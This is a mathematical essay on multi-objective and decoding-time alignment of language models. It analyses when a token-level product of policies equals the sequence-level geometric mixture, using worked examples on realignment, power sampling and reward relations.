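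Faria and Smith recommend pooling conditional distributions one variable at a time, because experts may know more about some variables than others. The token-level product does this with fixed weights, in the order the tokens appear. They also point out that each ordering of the variables gives a different class of pools. $P^*$ does not depend on the ordering. If the policies in the worked example chose the last letter first, the scores of $e$, $x$ and $y$ would be 0.5, 0.15 and 0.15. The last letter would then determine the first, so the token-level product would give exactly the mixture's probabilities, 0.625, 0.1875 and 0.1875.

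## Is the match automatic when there is only one objective?

The token-level product is exact when all the weight is on one policy. If $w_1=1$ and the other weights are zero, the score of a next token is $g(v\mid s)=\pi_1(v\mid s)$. These scores sum to 1, so every step normaliser is 1 and $q$ is $\pi_1$. The mixture $P^*$ is also $\pi_1$, since the probabilities of complete responses sum to 1.

The product is also exact when all the policies are identical. Multiplying $\pi^{w_1}\pi^{w_2}\cdots$ gives $\pi^{w_1+w_2+\cdots}=\pi$, both for single tokens and for complete responses. Identical policies can come from different rewards, since adding a constant to a reward does not change its optimal policy.

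"One objective" can also mean one reward, in which case the match can fail. It fails when a developer blends a trained policy with its reference to change the regularisation strength, or when a sampler raises a single model's probabilities to a power.

### One reward at a different strength

Developers have to choose $\beta$ before training, and finding a good value usually takes several training runs. The method of Liu and colleagues, decoding-time realignment, trains once at $\beta$ and imitates training at $\beta/\lambda$ during generation. Training on $r$ at strength $\beta/\lambda$ has the same optimum as training on $\lambda r$ at strength $\beta$. The reward $\lambda r$ is the weighted sum $\lambda r+(1-\lambda)\cdot 0$, and the reference policy is the optimum for a reward of zero, so the formula for the sequence-level mixture gives

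$$\pi_\lambda(u)=\frac{1}{C_\lambda}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(u)^{1-\lambda}\,\pi_1(u)^{\lambda}.$$

Liu and colleagues conclude that the optimal policy at every reward strength is a geometric mixture of the same two models, with different weights. Changing the strength of one reward therefore means combining two different policies, and so does blending policies trained on a reward and its opposite.

The formula for $\pi_\lambda$ holds for complete responses, but the sampler applies the same exponents to next-token probabilities. This is exact at $\lambda=0$ and $\lambda=1$, where all the weight is on one model. For other values, Liu and colleagues call it an approximation and do not expect it to match a retrained model perfectly.

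Soft values show where the error comes from. Let

$$V^{(\lambda)}(s)=\frac{\beta}{\lambda}\log\sum_c\pi_{\text{ref}}(c\mid s)\,e^{\lambda r(sc)/\beta}$$

be the soft value at strength $\beta/\lambda$, so that $V^{(1)}$ is the soft value at the original strength. Then

$$\pi_\lambda(v\mid s)\ \text{is proportional to}\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(v\mid s)\,e^{\lambda V^{(\lambda)}(sv)/\beta},$$
$$q(v\mid s)\ \text{is proportional to}\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(v\mid s)\,e^{\lambda V^{(1)}(sv)/\beta}.$$

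The token-level rule applies the new regularisation strength to the next token but uses values computed at the old strength for the rest of the response. The soft value is close to the average reward over the reference policy's continuations when regularisation is very strong, and close to the highest available reward when it is very weak. A prefix with both high-reward and low-reward continuations therefore loses value when $\beta/\lambda$ rises and gains value when it falls. A prefix whose continuations all earn the same reward has the same value at every strength. The rule is exact only if, at each step, the change in strength shifts the values of all possible next tokens by the same amount.

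### An example with one reward

Let $\beta=1$, and let the reference policy choose the first tokens $a$ and $b$ equally often. After $a$, the response ends with the token $e$, and $e^{r}=25$. After $b$, the reference policy writes $x$ or $y$ with equal probability, with $e^{r}=1$ for $bx$ and $e^{r}=49$ for $by$. The average of $e^{r}$ after $b$ is $(1+49)/2=25$, the same as after $a$, so the trained policy $\pi_1$ also chooses $a$ and $b$ equally often.

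Now set $\lambda=\tfrac12$, which gives $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\pi_1$ equal weights and doubles the regularisation strength.

| Response | $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | $\pi_1$ | Square root of product | Exact policy at $\lambda=\tfrac12$ | Token-level product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $ae$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.556 | 0.5 |
| $bx$ | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.056 | 0.0625 |
| $by$ | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.389 | 0.4375 |

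The overlaps are $O(a)=1$ and $O(b)=0.8$, so the exact policy starts with $a$ with probability $0.5/0.9=5/9$. The closed form gives the same answer, since $e^{r/2}$ is $5$ for $a$ and averages $(1+7)/2=4$ for $b$. The token-level product combines two models that both start with $a$ half the time, so it also starts with $a$ half the time.

Because both models give $a$ probability ½, the token-level product does so for every $\lambda$. The exact probability changes considerably:

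| $\lambda$ | Strength $\beta/\lambda$ | Exact probability of $a$ | Token-level probability of $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.556 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.342 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.065 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.5 |

For $\lambda$ above 1 the error changes direction. The reference policy then has a negative weight, $1-\lambda$, and the overlap

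$$O(s)=\sum_c\pi_{\text{ref}}(c\mid s)\left(\frac{\pi_1(c\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(c\mid s)}\right)^{\lambda}$$

is at least 1, because the average of a $\lambda$-th power is at least the $\lambda$-th power of the average, which here is 1. The condition for exactness stays the same, since its proof does not use the signs of the weights. But disagreement after a token now raises that token's probability in the exact policy. At $\lambda=2$ the overlap after $b$ is about 1.92. Weak regularisation makes it worth choosing $b$, the only way to reach the highest reward, and the token-level rule misses this.

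### How well realignment works in practice

Liu and colleagues compared their method with retraining a model at each strength. With a reward for summaries of 40 to 50 tokens, the two approaches earned similar rewards and produced similar length distributions. For summaries of Reddit posts, they trained at $\beta=0.1$ and tried $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 10. A larger language model judged the summaries from realigned and retrained models similarly, even for $\lambda$ above 1.

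The appendix reports a second, less favourable measure, which is how often a model gives the human-preferred summary a higher average log-probability per token than the rejected one. On this measure the gap between realigned and retrained models grows with $\lambda$, and the paper says that when $\lambda$ is above 1 the rule "fails to be a good approximator". The two results are compatible, because different distributions over summaries can win equally often with a judge. Retrained models only approximate the optimum, so neither comparison measures the distance from $\pi_\lambda$ itself.

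At high values of $\lambda$ the text deteriorates, and in one sample at $\lambda=10$ words run together. It is unclear how much of this the token-level rule caused, because a model that is exactly optimal under very weak regularisation can also produce bad text if the reward has flaws to exploit. Liu and colleagues suggest using the method to find promising regularisation strengths and then retraining only at those. The approximation can then lead a developer to choose the wrong strength, but the final model does not use it to generate text.

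*DeRaDiff* (2026) extends the method to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many steps. It derives the geometric mixture for the finished image and again calls the step-by-step version an approximation.

### Powers of a single model

Even a single model can produce the gap if its weight is not 1. Programmers make a model's output less random by lowering its *temperature* $\tau$, which means raising each next-token probability to the power $\alpha=1/\tau$ and normalising at every step. The sequence-level counterpart is the *power distribution*, which raises the probabilities of complete responses to the power $\alpha$ and normalises once:

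$$\pi_\alpha(u)=\frac{\pi(u)^\alpha}{\sum_{u'}\pi(u')^\alpha}.$$

The power distribution is also the optimum for a single reward. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) takes the model itself as the reference policy and sets $r(u)=\beta(\alpha-1)\log\pi(u)$, which rewards responses to which the model already assigns high probability. The closed form gives $\pi(u)\,e^{r(u)/\beta}=\pi(u)^\alpha$ before normalisation.

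The condition for exactness still applies with a single model, because its proof does not need the weights to sum to one. The overlap is then $O(s)=\sum_c\pi(c\mid s)^\alpha$, which for $\alpha>1$ measures how concentrated the continuations are. It is 1 if only one continuation is possible and $N^{1-\alpha}$ if there are $N$ equally likely ones. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, derive the same term as the factor by which the power distribution differs from low-temperature sampling. They also note that the two agree on the last token, since no continuations remain after it.

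The step normaliser has a known meaning too. Its negative logarithm is

$$-\log\sum_v\pi(v\mid s)^\alpha=(\alpha-1)\,H_\alpha(s),$$

where $H_\alpha$ is the *Rényi entropy*, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 for a certain choice and $\log N$ for $N$ equally likely options. Lowering the temperature therefore gives the power distribution only if every response accumulates the same total entropy over its steps. Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpen Without Search*, arrive at this total from the other side, as the logarithm of the weight that corrects a low-temperature sample. A model that always writes ten tokens, each independent of the others, meets the condition. A neural language model practically never does, because it can end a response at any point.

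Suppose a model starts with $a$ with probability 0.4 and then has only one possible ending. It starts with $b$ with probability 0.6 and then chooses among ten equally likely endings, so each response that starts with $b$ has probability 0.06. Squaring the next-token probabilities gives $a$ the probability

$$\frac{0.4^2}{0.4^2+0.6^2}=\frac{0.16}{0.52}\approx0.308.$$

Squaring the probabilities of complete responses gives

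$$\frac{0.4^2}{0.4^2+10\times0.06^2}=\frac{0.16}{0.196}\approx0.816.$$

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, explain the difference as one of order. Lowering the temperature adds up the probabilities of all continuations of a token and then raises the sum to a power, whereas the power distribution raises each one to the power first and then adds. They also state when the two procedures favour different tokens. Let one token have probability $\varepsilon$ and a single ending, and let another have probability $\varepsilon'$ and $N$ equally likely endings. The power distribution favours the single ending and low temperature favours the many endings whenever

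$$\frac{\varepsilon'}{N^{1-1/\alpha}}<\varepsilon<\varepsilon'.$$

In the example, the left-hand side is $0.6/\sqrt{10}\approx0.19$, so 0.4 lies in the range. Low-temperature sampling and the power distribution can disagree arbitrarily strongly. If $b$ is $R$ times as likely as $a$, low temperature gives $a$ probability $1/(1+R^\alpha)$, which is tiny for large $R$, but with enough endings after $b$, the power distribution still makes $a$ more likely than $b$. An appendix to *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), a later paper with the same main title, builds a two-token model of this kind.

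### Greedy search and the most probable response

In the example, greedy search starts with $b$ and returns a response with probability 0.06, but the most probable response starts with $a$ and has probability 0.4.

As Talwar and colleagues note, greedy search is what remains of sampling when the temperature goes to zero, and the power distribution settles on the most probable response as $\alpha$ goes to infinity. In the example, a larger exponent therefore drives the two procedures further apart:

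| $\alpha$ | Probability of $a$ at temperature $1/\alpha$ | Probability of $a$ in the power distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.308 | 0.816 |
| 4 | 0.165 | 0.995 |
| towards infinity | 0 | 1 |

This matters for multi-objective decoding, whose theorem is about the most probable response under $P^*$ but whose simplest rule is greedy. With all the weight on one policy, $q$ and $P^*$ are identical, but the greedy rule would still start with $b$ in this example, while the most probable response starts with $a$. A beam search that keeps two partial responses would find the most probable response here, but no fixed number of partial responses guarantees finding it in general.

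### Sampling from the power distribution

Interest in the power distribution comes from a debate about reinforcement learning for reasoning. Several researchers suspect that such training mostly makes a model's likely answers likelier, without adding new abilities. Karan and Du reasoned that sampling from the power distribution of the untrained model should then give similar results. They used a Metropolis–Hastings sampler, which picks a random position in the text, rewrites everything after it, and keeps or rejects the new version according to a ratio of probabilities. The intractable normaliser cancels in that ratio. With $\alpha=4$ they obtained these percentages of correct answers on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems:

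| Model | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |

Power sampling came close to reinforcement learning on the two Qwen models and beat it on Phi, where the training had hardly helped. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems outside the mathematical training data, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 57.3% with power sampling and 53.7% after reinforcement learning. Power sampling generated about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. However, most of the improvement on MATH500 does not require the sequence-level distribution. Lowering the temperature accounts for 19.4 of the 25.2 points that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained.

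Later work made the sampling more efficient. Ji and colleagues estimate the overlap after each candidate token from sampled continuations, and report less than a tenth of the delay of Metropolis–Hastings. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, concentrate the rewriting on positions where the model is uncertain, because they find the power distribution differs from the original model mainly there. Potraghloo and colleagues extend sixteen candidates in parallel and duplicate the promising ones, which raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy from 66.8% to 79.2% on 250 MATH500 problems. They then trained the model on such samples, and the trained model kept 94% of that gain when generating a single answer.

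Talwar and colleagues doubt that these samplers reach the power distribution. In their tests, Metropolis–Hastings got stuck near likely responses, and the final candidates of a parallel sampler shared only six distinct beginnings. The averages that Ji and colleagues use depend almost entirely on the most probable continuation in the sample. A crude alternative keeps the four most probable of sixteen partial responses every 64 tokens and copies them. It scored 70.0% on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 70.6% for the parallel sampler and 63.1% for low temperature. Favouring likely responses over likely tokens seems to help, but these scores are weak evidence that the power distribution in particular is responsible.

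They also trained models to match the power distribution more closely, with mixed results. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 78.4%, compared with 75.4% at low temperature and 76.9% with the parallel sampler. Phi-3.5-mini-instruct reached 43.6%, below the parallel sampler's 46.6%. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B ended up producing very short responses.

The end marker explains this collapse because its overlap of 1 is higher than that of most other tokens, so the power distribution stops more readily than low-temperature sampling. Karan and Du's power samples averaged 679 tokens, compared with 600 for ordinary sampling, which is consistent with the suspicion that their sampler had not converged. Potraghloo and colleagues deliberately remove the advantage of stopping early. Their sampler applies to each finished candidate the average penalty that unfinished ones continue to accumulate, which moves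 it away from the exact power distribution.

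## Which relations between the rewards make the match exact?

The token-level product is not guaranteed to be exact when the rewards are *affinely related*, meaning that each is a multiple of another plus a constant. It is exact if the rewards differ only by a constant, but then the policies are identical. The phrase can also describe soft values, meaning that the soft value of the combined reward is the weighted sum of the separate soft values plus a term shared by all next tokens. That relation does guarantee exactness, because it restates the condition for exactness.

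### A combined soft value equal to the weighted sum plus a shared term

The logarithm of the overlap after token $v$ is $\big(V_w(sv)-\sum_i w_iV_i(sv)\big)/\beta$. The overlaps after all next tokens are therefore equal exactly when there is a number $k(s)$ such that

$$V_w(sv)=\sum_i w_i V_i(sv)+k(s)\qquad\text{for every allowed next token } v.$$

The term $k(s)$ may differ between prefixes but not between the next tokens at one prefix. It is zero wherever the response may stop.

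This gives no new way to check for exactness, because the check requires $V_w$, which combining separate policies was supposed to make unnecessary. A weighted sum of rewards does not guarantee the relation either. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues, 2022) extends the correction of Hunt and colleagues to any function of the rewards. One part of the extended correction measures how far the function is from linear. That part vanishes for a weighted sum, but the divergence between the policies remains.

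The sum would always be right if value were defined as the plain average reward $U_i(s)$ that a response earns when the reference policy finishes it from prefix $s$. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) uses this definition and adds the value to the reference policy's logits. Averages are linear, so $U_w(s)=\sum_i w_iU_i(s)$ at every prefix. If each policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(v\mid s)\,e^{U_i(sv)/\beta}$, their token-level product is exactly the policy that the same rule gives for the weighted reward. *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2026) applies the same idea to diffusion models, with an objective for each denoising step and values computed under the reference policy. It obtains a closed-form optimum for any weighted reward without retraining.

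However, these policies are optimal for a different objective. *Controlled Decoding* notes that its tokenwise formulation is more restrictive than the sequence-level one. In the one-reward example with $e^r=25$ after $a$ and $e^r=1$ or $49$ after $b$, the average reward is $\log 25$ after $a$ and $\log 7$ after $b$. The average-value rule therefore starts with $b$ with probability $7/32\approx0.22$, while the sequence-level optimum at $\beta=1$ does so with probability 0.5. The probabilities differ because the average doesn't account for a policy's ability to learn to write the better ending.

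### Rewards that differ by a constant

Rewards that differ by a constant have the same optimal policy, so their mixture is that same policy. Conversely, rewards with the same optimal policy differ only by a constant, because the closed form determines each reward from its policy up to a constant.

Two reward schemes can score individual tokens very differently and still produce the same policy if their total rewards differ only by a constant. Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues show that an optimal regularised policy stays the same if one adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for each step from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any bounded function of the state. Using an earlier result by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, they conclude that no other additions have this property. When $\gamma=1$, the added terms cancel between neighbouring tokens, leaving only $\Phi$ at the end of the response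 minus $\Phi$ at the start. If $\Phi$ has the same value for all finished responses, the total reward changes by a constant.

In a less trivial case, the match is exact because the difference between the rewards depends only on the first token. Suppose two rewards are the same except that one adds a bonus when the first token is a greeting. The policies then disagree about the first token and agree about everything after it, so every overlap $O(sv)$ is 1 and the token-level product is exact. For models that can stop at any point, the difference depends only on the first token in every exact case, by the condition on the end marker.

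### One reward as a multiple of another

Now let $r_2=k\,r_1+c$. The constant $c$ has no effect on the policies, but the factor $k$ does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, multiplying a reward by a positive constant multiplies the optimal value by the same constant. *Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2023) shows that this equality becomes an inequality when there is a penalty for diverging from a reference policy. It also shows that if the reward's sign is reversed, the optimal soft value is at least the negative of the original. It can be much higher, because a policy optimized for the reversed reward can steer towards outputs that score low on the original reward.

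This is enough to build a counterexample with $k=-1$. Let $\beta=1$ and $r_2=-r_1$, and give the two objectives equal weights. The reference policy starts with $a$ or $b$ with equal probability. After $a$, the response ends with $e$, and $r_1=0$. After $b$, the reference policy writes $x$ or $y$ with equal probability, and $r_1$ is $\log 3$ for $bx$ and $-\log 3$ for $by$.

The combined reward is zero on every response, so the optimal policy is the reference policy, which starts with $b$ with probability 0.5. But each separate policy finds $b$ attractive, since

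$$V_1(b)=V_2(b)=\log\frac{3+\frac13}{2}=\log\frac53\approx0.51,\qquad V_1(a)=V_2(a)=0.$$

Both policies therefore start with $b$ with probability $\frac{5/3}{1+5/3}=0.625$, and so does their token-level product.

| Response | Reference | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Mixture $P^*$ | Token-level product $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $ae$ | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| $bx$ | 0.25 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.3125 |
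| $by$ | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.5625 | 0.25 | 0.3125 |

The overlaps are $O(a)=1$ and $O(b)=0.6$, which confirms the failure. The token-level product moves away from the reference policy by about 0.03 in KL divergence but gains no reward.

The same example shows that relations between the separate soft values are not sufficient either. At the first token, the two objectives have equal soft values, which is a stronger condition than an affine relation. These values measure how much each policy can gain after $b$, but they don't reflect that the two policies gain it on different responses.

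The match can also fail when one reward is a positive multiple $k$ of the other. Blending a policy with its reference is the case $k=0$, because the reference corresponds to the same reward at zero strength. Replacing zero with a small positive $k$ changes the probabilities only slightly, so a mismatch at $k=0$ persists when $k$ is small enough.

Multiples matter in practice because separately trained reward models have no common scale. *Swiss-Knife* (2026), a framework for steering a model with several objectives during generation, reports that the reward with the highest variance dominates the combination regardless of its weight. Rescaling a reward changes the trained policy, the mixture $P^*$ and the error of the token-level product.

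### The combination that needs no relation between the rewards

There is a way to combine rewards that gives the combined soft value exactly, however the rewards are related. The exponential $e^{V_i(s)/\beta}$ is the reference policy's average of $e^{r_i/\beta}$, so it is the exponentials that add up. If the combined reward is

$$r(u)=\beta\log\sum_i w_i e^{r_i(u)/\beta},\qquad\text{then}\qquad V(s)=\beta\log\sum_i w_i e^{V_i(s)/\beta}$$

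at every prefix. van Niekerk and colleagues prove this for tasks with deterministic transitions whose rewards differ only at the end, and text generation with a reward for the complete response meets both requirements. Adamczyk, Tiomkin and Kulkarni (2023), in *Leveraging Prior Knowledge in Reinforcement Learning via Double-Sided Bounds*, extend the result to non-negative weights that do not sum to one. They observe that exact results of this kind usually need restrictive assumptions about the rewards, the transitions and the form of the combination, and leave open which other conditions would work.

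This reward is high when a response does well on either objective, whereas the weighted sum favors responses that do well on both. Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues (2018) argue in *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* that doing well on both is more useful for robots, which must, for instance, reach a target and avoid an obstacle. The same is true of an assistant that should be helpful and harmless. The optimum for the "either" reward is a weighted average of the policies' response distributions, not a product. Its weights are proportional to $w_iN_i$, and the policies alone do not determine the constants $N_i$.

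In the example with opposite rewards, the "either" reward is 0 on $ae$ and $\log\frac53$ on both $bx$ and $by$. Its optimal policy gives the three responses probabilities 0.375, 0.3125 and 0.3125, and the token-level product gives the same probabilities. They match exactly only because the example is symmetrical, but the match illustrates the optimism that Hunt and colleagues found in the uncorrected combination.

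### The same spread of rewards after every next token

A more useful condition uses the joint distribution of the rewards when the reference policy finishes the response after $sv$. *The token-level product is exact if, at every reachable prefix $s$, this distribution is the same for every allowed next token $v$, apart from a shift.* The shift may be different for each reward and each token.

To prove this, let $X_1,\dots,X_m$ be random variables with the common joint distribution at $s$, and let $d_i(v)$ be the shift of reward $i$ after token $v$. The rewards after $sv$ are then distributed as $X_i+d_i(v)$. Writing $\mathbb E$ for the average, we get

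$$V_i(sv)=d_i(v)+\beta\log\mathbb E\,e^{X_i/\beta},$$
$$V_w(sv)=\sum_i w_i d_i(v)+\beta\log\mathbb E\,e^{\sum_i w_iX_i/\beta}.$$

The shifts cancel in the difference $V_w(sv)-\sum_i w_iV_i(sv)$, and the remainder does not depend on $v$. The overlaps are therefore equal at every prefix, so the product is exact.

A variant of the example with opposite rewards illustrates the condition. The reference policy now writes $x$ or $y$ with equal probability after $a$ as well as after $b$. The first reward is $\log 3$ for $x$ and $-\log 3$ for $y$, and the second is the reverse. The first reward alone also includes a bonus of $\log 4$ for every response that starts with $b$.

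| Response | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Mixture $P^*$ | Token-level product $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $ax$ | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| $ay$ | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| $bx$ | 0.72 | 0.05 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| $by$ | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

Whether the first letter is $a$ or $b$, one policy then writes $x$ nine times out of ten and the other writes $y$ nine times out of ten. The overlap is 0.6 after either letter, and the token-level product is exact. The combined reward is 0 after $a$ and $\frac12\log4=\log2$ after $b$, so the optimal policy and the product both choose $b$ twice as often as $a$.

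Haarnoja and colleagues say that a combined policy will be closer to optimal if the separate policies agree on an action or are indifferent to each other's choices. Their bound guarantees a small error when the policies are close, but here the error is zero even though the policies conflict sharply.

The condition must involve the joint distribution of the rewards. Suppose that after $a$ both rewards are $\log3$ or both are $-\log3$, while after $b$ one is $\log3$ and the other $-\log3$. Each reward on its own has the same distribution after either letter, so every policy starts with $b$ half the time, and so does $q$. But only $a$ has an ending that satisfies both objectives, so the mixture starts with $b$ with probability only $1/(1+\frac53)=0.375$.

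The condition is not necessary either, because overlaps can be equal by accident. Suppose the two policies write $x$ with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 after $a$, and with probabilities 0.98 and 0.2312 after $b$. With equal weights, the overlap is $0.3+0.3=0.6$ after $a$ and $0.476+0.124=0.6$ after $b$. With weights $\frac14$ and $\frac34$, the overlaps differ, at about 0.69 and 0.64. The shift condition does not depend on the weights or $\beta$, so when it holds, the product is exact for all of them. This matters if users will choose the weights during generation.

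### Why only the difference between the rewards matters

For two objectives, one can weaken the condition. Let $D=r_2-r_1$. Policy 2 assigns probabilities to continuations in proportion to $\pi_1(c\mid s)\,e^{D/\beta}$, and putting this into the definition of the overlap gives

$$O(s)=\frac{\mathbb E_1\,e^{w_2D/\beta}}{\big(\mathbb E_1\,e^{D/\beta}\big)^{w_2}},$$

where $\mathbb E_1$ is the average over continuations that policy 1 writes from $s$. Only the distribution of $D$ appears in this formula. The product is therefore exact if $D$ has the same distribution after every next token, apart from a shift, when policy 1 finishes the response.

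Anything that the two rewards share cancels. For example, if both reward models penalise bad grammar equally, it does not matter that the grammar is less predictable after one token than after another. The greeting example is also a special case, since the first token fixes $D$.

### Gaussian rewards and small rewards

If the rewards after a prefix have a joint Gaussian distribution under the reference policy, the overlap has a simple formula. For a Gaussian variable $X$, $\log\mathbb E\,e^{X/\beta}$ equals the mean divided by $\beta$ plus the variance divided by $2\beta^2$. Applying this to each reward and to the weighted reward, we find that the means cancel:

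$$\log O(s)=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(w_1r_1+w_2r_2\mid s)-w_1\mathrm{Var}(r_1\mid s)-w_2\mathrm{Var}(r_2\mid s)}{2\beta^2}.$$

Expanding the first variance and using $w_1+w_2=1$ turns this into

$$\log O(s)=-\frac{w_1w_2\,\mathrm{Var}(r_1-r_2\mid s)}{2\beta^2}.$$

With more than two objectives, the right-hand side is the sum of such terms over all pairs. Rewards on a finite set of responses cannot be exactly Gaussian, but the formula holds approximately for other distributions if the rewards vary little compared with $\beta$. This is because the mean and variance give the first two terms in the expansion of $\log\mathbb E\,e^{X/\beta}$ for small $X/\beta$, and the remaining terms are of third order or higher.

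The example with opposite rewards shows how small the rewards must be for the variance formula to be accurate. Let the rewards after $b$ be $\pm x$ instead of $\pm\log3$, with $\beta=1$. The exact overlap is then $1/\cosh x$, while the variance formula gives $e^{-x^2/2}$.

| Reward size $x$ | Exact overlap after $b$ | Variance approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| 0.5 | 0.887 | 0.882 |
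| $\log3\approx1.1$ | 0.600 | 0.547 |
| 2 | 0.266 | 0.135 |
| 3 | 0.099 | 0.011 |

The approximation is good up to rewards of about the size of $\beta$. Beyond that it greatly exaggerates the disagreement in this example.

Hunt and colleagues use a related shortcut to avoid learning a separate correction for every set of weights. They learn the correction for equal weights and multiply it by $4w_1w_2$ for other weights, which is exactly how the variance formula scales. They justify this by assuming that the policies are Gaussian with equal variances and that the correction does not depend on the action, but they admit that these assumptions are unjustified. If the correction did not depend on the action, normalisation would remove it, so no correction would be needed. The shortcut still performed almost as well as the full correction in their experiments, except on the task with the moving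 point and three coloured squares.

The size of the variance matters much less than whether it differs between next tokens. Comparing two tokens $v$ and $v'$, the mixture multiplies the odds that $q$ gives to $v$ by approximately

$$\exp\left(-\frac{w_1w_2\,\big[\mathrm{Var}(r_1-r_2\mid sv)-\mathrm{Var}(r_1-r_2\mid sv')\big]}{2\beta^2}\right).$$

With $\beta=1$, equal weights and Gaussian rewards, a variance of 4 after each of the two tokens is a severe conflict, with overlaps of about 0.61, but it causes no error in the token-level product. A variance of 0 after one token and 0.4 after the other is a much milder conflict, but it makes the product's odds wrong by about 5%. If $q$ gives each token probability 0.5, the mixture gives the token with variance 0.4 a probability of about 0.488.

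Such differences are likely in language. When a user makes a borderline request, a reply that begins with "Sorry" will probably be a refusal, with predictable scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. A reply that begins with "Sure" could be very helpful and rather harmful, or cautious and of little use. The difference between the two rewards therefore probably varies more after "Sure". If so, the token-level product gives "Sure" a higher probability than the weighted objective warrants.

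## What if the next token fixes the rest of the response?

The token-level product is exact if each possible first token leaves only one way to finish the response. Suppose that a response beginning with $sv$ can only continue with $c_v$. Every policy then gives $c_v$ probability 1, so

$$O(sv)=\prod_i 1^{w_i}=1.$$

If this holds for every candidate $v$, the overlaps at $s$ are all equal, as the general condition requires. At later prefixes there is only one possible next token, so $q$ must give it the right probability. If each candidate fixes the rest only from some later prefix onwards, $q$ has the right next-token probabilities from that prefix on but may be wrong before it.

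The soft values give the same result. With a single continuation, the average in their definition has one term:

$$V_i(sv)=\beta\log e^{r_i(svc_v)/\beta}=r_i(svc_v).$$

The soft value is just the final reward, and $V_w(sv)=\sum_i w_iV_i(sv)$ follows at once.

In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) write the optimal value of choosing a token as the sum of the token's reward, a term for the reference policy, and the value of what follows. The last token of a response has no third term. They also point out that the original derivation of direct preference optimization equates the value of a response with its reward, which is correct if the whole response counts as a single choice, but not if each token is a separate choice. For a one-token response, these two cases are the same.

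### Class labels and multiple-choice letters

A model that answers with a class label or a letter meets the condition if the answer is a single token and generation stops after it. Suppose two equally weighted policies answer a question with options A, B and C. Policy 1 gives the letters probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and policy 2 gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. For each letter, the square root of the product of the two probabilities is 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2 respectively, and dividing each by their sum gives both $P^*$ and $q$.

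Now suppose both policies reason before they answer. One line of reasoning always leads to A, and the other leads to B or C. Each policy chooses each line half the time. After the second line, policy 1 concludes B with probability 0.8 and C with probability 0.2, and policy 2 has these probabilities swapped. Overall, each policy gives the three letters the same probabilities as before.

| Answer | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Mixture $P^*$ | $q$, letter alone | $q$, reasoning first |
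|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.556 | 0.556 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.222 | 0.222 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.222 | 0.222 | 0.25 |

The overlap is 1 after the first line of reasoning and $0.4+0.4=0.8$ after the second. The token-level product assigns probabilities to the two lines without accounting for the later disagreement about B and C, so it gives the second line too much probability.

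In this example, only one text leads to each letter. In real reasoning, many texts can lead to the same letter, and this changes the mixture itself, because the mixture multiplies the probabilities of whole texts. A letter loses probability under $P^*$ if the policies reach it by different arguments, even if they agree on the letter.

Labels that span several tokens can cause the same error even when the response contains no reasoning. If a moderation model chooses between "safe", "unsafe: violence" and "unsafe: fraud", the token "unsafe" does not determine the category. A developer can avoid the problem by giving each label its own one-token code.

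### Deterministic transitions

Papers on reinforcement learning often describe text generation as deterministic, but this doesn't imply that the product is always exact. They mean that the *transition* from one prefix to the next is certain, because the sampler only appends the chosen token. Rafailov and colleagues define a language model's transitions this way. *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization* (2024) extends the description to models that call tools, where transitions remain deterministic if the tool adds no randomness.

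A deterministic transition fixes only the next prefix. The sampler still draws every later token, so the continuation remains random. In the example above, choosing the second line of reasoning determines the next prefix, but either B or C can follow.

van Niekerk and colleagues assume deterministic transitions throughout their work on combining tasks, and for averaged values they still have only a bound. Their experiments include a video game in which an agent moves one step at a time and collects coloured shapes. They averaged the action values for collecting blue objects and for collecting squares, hoping to obtain an agent that fetches the blue square. This worked well in general, but the average had local optima, and the agent behaved suboptimally near beige squares. The experiment had no KL penalty, so it illustrates the problem in a slightly different setting.

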